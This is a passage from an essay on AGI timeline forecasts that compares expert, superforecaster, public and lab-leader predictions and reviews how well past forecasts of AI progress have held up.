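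The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both this wave and the first one, in summer 2025, raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 on average. On a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A forecaster can expect AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 without expecting the panel to call it AGI.

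### Choosing the respondents

Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff but 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

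The difference isn't only a matter of how much people know about AI, since experts disagree too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs. This is probably both because optimists choose to work at labs and because lab staff have seen things that academics haven't.

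Experts disagree even when the question is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

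Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give early dates. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave an average 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That was two years later than the site's figure a year before, so forecasts don't always move earlier. The Metaculus definition of AGI is too strict in including robotics and too lax in not testing for original scientific insight or long projects.

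The earliest dates now come from outside the labs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the boldest of them had given the AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and they admit that their model had treated such a large contribution from AI as very unlikely.

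These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, though Lifland and colleagues are urging one. If people take the warning seriously and act to prevent AGI, the forecast date could prove wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects similar revisions. For example, Dwarkesh Patel had argued a year earlier that AI's inability to learn on the job counted against imminent AGI, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

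### Whose forecasts have held up

The usual reason for discounting the lab leaders' forecasts is that an early date for AGI helps them raise money. People who thought AGI was far off would also have been less likely to found or run these companies. But 80,000 Hours points out that the leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else. Academic researchers have less to gain from an early date, but knowing how to build one kind of algorithm doesn't make someone good at predicting a whole field. Superforecasters have a record of good forecasts but know less about AI.

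Track records can help resolve this disagreement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

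Some of the misses were large. Todd, a LEAP panelist who is more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

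The LEAP panel had a similar experience while its 2026 survey was still open. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

Todd attributes some of his own errors to treating exponential growth as linear. After seeing a score double from 2 to 4 percent, a forecaster may expect a score of 10 percent to rise to 12, when another doubling would take it to 20. He also overestimated the chance that the faster progress since 2024 would fade.

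AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online tracker of prominent predictions, shows a less flattering record for the industry. Only one of its five settled forecasts had come true by September 2026. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the tracker focuses on the most attention-grabbing claims. Its result is also compatible with Todd's, because the tracker marks a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd counts it as a near miss.

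If Todd's rule held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. For AGI to arrive in 2040, Eliot's date, even three years would have to stretch more than fourfold. But there is little reason to trust the rule over longer periods, because Todd tested it on one period of fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will seem accurate. Looking at a longer history, 80,000 Hours judges the company leaders too optimistic.

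The forecasts Todd scored also differ from a forecast of AGI. Most were about test scores and revenue, which can rise quickly while other things lag. Under LEAP's definition, AGI has to cover every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever job is hardest to automate, and success in mathematics is little evidence about that job. Most forecasters who looked at the wider economy correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

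His results still give a reason to suspect that survey dates are too late, but not a way to work out by how much. The researchers' date for a great mathematical problem was about 28 years too late, but subtracting 28 years from the 2047 date for AGI would give 2019, which has already passed. It makes more sense to treat each survey as a record of opinion on the day people answered. The LEAP experts who chose 2050 did so before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution and before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, and some of them would presumably answer differently now. Similarly, if Eliot's 2040 date rests on expert agreement, it has to change when the experts change their minds, and the researchers' date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.
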